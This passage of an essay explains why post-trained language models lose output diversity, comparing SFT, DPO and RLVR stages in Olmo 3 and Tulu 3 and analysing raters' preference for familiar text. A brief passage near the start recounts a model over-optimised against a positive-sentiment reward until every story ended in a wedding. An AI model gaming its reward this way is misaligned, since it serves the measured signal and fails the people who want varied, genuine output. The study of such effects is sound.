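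According to the 2023 post, a KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its base model, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such restraint. This holds only if the penalty's weight, β, is large enough, since the optimum under a weak penalty can put nearly all the probability on one answer. But according to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, cited in a later note in the post, RLHF lowered the entropy of the model's answers to test questions and made it less calibrated. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer 70% probability.

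One commenter objected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. The 2022 post had described an OpenAI model trained too long against a reward for positive sentiment, until all its stories ended in a wedding party. Such a model can vary the wording and plot before the wedding, so its token entropy may look normal. The commenter also found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's, the reverse of what the entropy measurements suggested.

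### Comparing checkpoints of one open model

Neither post could isolate a cause, because OpenAI had not released the training data or the intermediate checkpoints. Open models allow better tests. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues (2024), which found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across different prompts. The 2026 paper then traces this loss through the training stages of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model.

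Its developers applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then RLVR without a KL penalty. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. It uses neither rollouts nor a separate reward model, but in theory it has the same KL-penalised optimum as RLHF.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo's Think models write out their reasoning before answering, its Instruct models answer directly, and its RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. The table shows each training stage's effect on this variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

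| Model line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

RLVR had little effect on average, though in the Instruct line it removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K. The RL-Zero models preserved variety, but at least on GSM8K, this may be because reinforcement learning had changed them so little. They solved 50% to 61% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model.

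The large loss of variety during SFT probably reflects the training data. Imitation reproduces whatever variety the examples contain, and the Think models imitated the reasoning of only two other models. The Instruct line continued from the Think line's SFT checkpoint but used more varied sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. One of the two models that the Think line imitated, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may have contributed indirectly here too.

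In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues applied a similar measure of variety to poems by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT removed more in absolute terms, but each stage roughly halved what was left. In Olmo, DPO removed 37% of the remaining variety in the Instruct line and 11% in the Think line. The absolute losses exaggerate the importance of SFT because it comes first and has more variety to remove.

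Other studies trace the loss of diversity to different training stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the most damaging stage varies between model families, and that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they are meant to match. Specific repeated details can also come directly from training texts. The character-name paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and use the name Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

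The Olmo results also support the objection to token entropy. As the models' answers became more alike in meaning, their wording often stayed just as varied or became more varied. In the Think model's stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Neither the Olmo nor the Tulu comparison tests the classic form of RLHF, in which a learned reward model scores rollouts. Researchers could test it by training copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same preference data in three ways: with DPO, with PPO and a reward model, and by imitating only the preferred answers. Reinforcement learning itself would be responsible if the PPO copy lost the most variety at equal quality, while a similar loss in all three copies would mean that the preferences were the cause.

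### Why sampling settings are not the main cause

Low temperatures and truncation make answers more alike, but they can't explain most of the difference between base models and chatbots. Text-davinci-002 repeated itself at T = 1, and Karouzos and colleagues used the same settings (T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95) for every checkpoint. Long's conjecture that tokenisation helps create the typical AI style has the same problem, because the sameness persists at T = 1, where the sampling bias disappears.

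*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model asked to choose among options with equal probability returned the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap between the logits exceeded 14, so the odds were more than a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1. Reducing them to 2 to 1 would take a temperature of about 20, at which the model would also choose many nonsensical tokens.

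Sampling settings can still indirectly affect a new model's output if developers generate its SFT examples at a low temperature, because the model imitates the sharpened text.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the preference data would cause mode collapse even if the reward model and the optimisation were perfect. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. To represent this, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

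r(s) = r_true(s) + α log p_ref(s),

where r_true(s) is the answer's real quality and p_ref(s), its probability under the base model, stands for familiarity. (Here α is the strength of the raters' preference, not the exponent of the power distribution.) They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.

The KL-penalised optimum multiplies p_ref(s) by exp(r(s)/β). The familiarity term contributes exp(α log p_ref(s)/β), which equals p_ref(s) to the power α/β. The optimum is therefore

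p*(s) ∝ p_ref(s)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(s)/β).

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it cancels when they are compared. This leaves the power distribution, which applies a temperature of β/(α + β) to complete outputs. If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, and an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Training builds this low temperature into the model, so its outputs are sharpened even when a user samples at T = 1. As with any power distribution, the sharpening doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

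To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They fitted a model that predicts which answer got the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in average log-probability per token. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

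These values cannot go directly into the formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output, while the estimate uses the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The table shows the temperature that each version implies.

| β | If 0.57 applied to the whole output | If 0.57 applies to the per-token average, 100 tokens |
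|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 0.0018 | 0.15 |

At β = 0.1, the first version predicts almost greedy behaviour, while the second predicts almost no change. The second matches how Zhang and colleagues measured α, so familiarity would sharpen the model strongly only under a weak KL penalty. In the second version, the exponent also depends on the number of tokens, so it again varies with the length and the tokeniser.

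Another objection is that equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer is probably more predictable than a muddled one, and raters have good reason to find it more helpful. Part of α may therefore measure real quality. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets and found that the preferred answer had the higher base-model probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the four, so the result for that dataset doesn't show a human bias.

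The argument also doesn't explain all of the lost variety. In Tulu 3, about 70% of the drop came during SFT, before any preference training. Raising probabilities to a power never changes how equally good answers rank by probability, so it can't turn a slight preference for 42 into a strong one for 97. Familiarity plausibly causes some of the loss during preference training, but Zhang and colleagues haven't shown how much.

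### When the user wants one answer

Some loss of entropy is intentional. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and a well-calibrated model assigns it an 80% probability. If the model samples its answer, it answers "yes" 80% of the time and is right in 68% of cases. Always answering "yes" would be right in 80%. Always answering "probably" would be better still, because it also conveys the uncertainty to the user. Lower entropy in GPT-4's answers is therefore not a fault in itself, as long as the model expresses its uncertainty in words.

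Some of the lost variety was among incorrect answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers.

| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | under 10% |
| MBPP (code) | 38% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |

Most of the loss of diversity on HumanEval came from removing errors, while on IFEval most of it came from producing a narrower range of acceptable answers. Even that narrower range does little harm to someone who needs one correct answer.

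The defence fails when the favoured answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the majority answer from 16 samples was less accurate than a single answer for every model. A user who asks again to check would often get the same misconception, which would make it seem more reliable.

A model that always answers 97 fails a user who asks for a random number, but giving every valid number the same reward doesn't discourage this. An ordinary reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't penalise repetition across conversations. On contested questions, repetition can also hide legitimate disagreement. On PRISM, a set of value-laden conversations, the Think model's answers had 78% less variety than the base model's, although this measure doesn't identify which viewpoints disappeared.

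Creative writing is the hardest case because training brings both a clear benefit and a clear loss. In comparisons judged by another language model, stories from the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The judge compared individual stories, so a model that wrote the same excellent story every time could have won just as often. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three stories beginning "Without a goodbye" all continue with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. This repetition is a problem for a writer looking for ideas, though not for someone who reads only one of the stories.

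Better prompting recovers some of the variety, so the model has not lost all of it. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. For Tulu 3 after DPO, this raised the variety of poems from 10.8% to about 30%.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
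| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, probably because the model can avoid jokes it has just written. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. On the poem task, quality was comparable to the other prompting methods, so good writing doesn't seem to require this much repetition.

Developers could address the problem in training by giving common answers less reward, as the IPS-GRPO method does. They would have to limit this to requests where variety is useful, because the same reward would encourage the model to contradict itself on factual questions.
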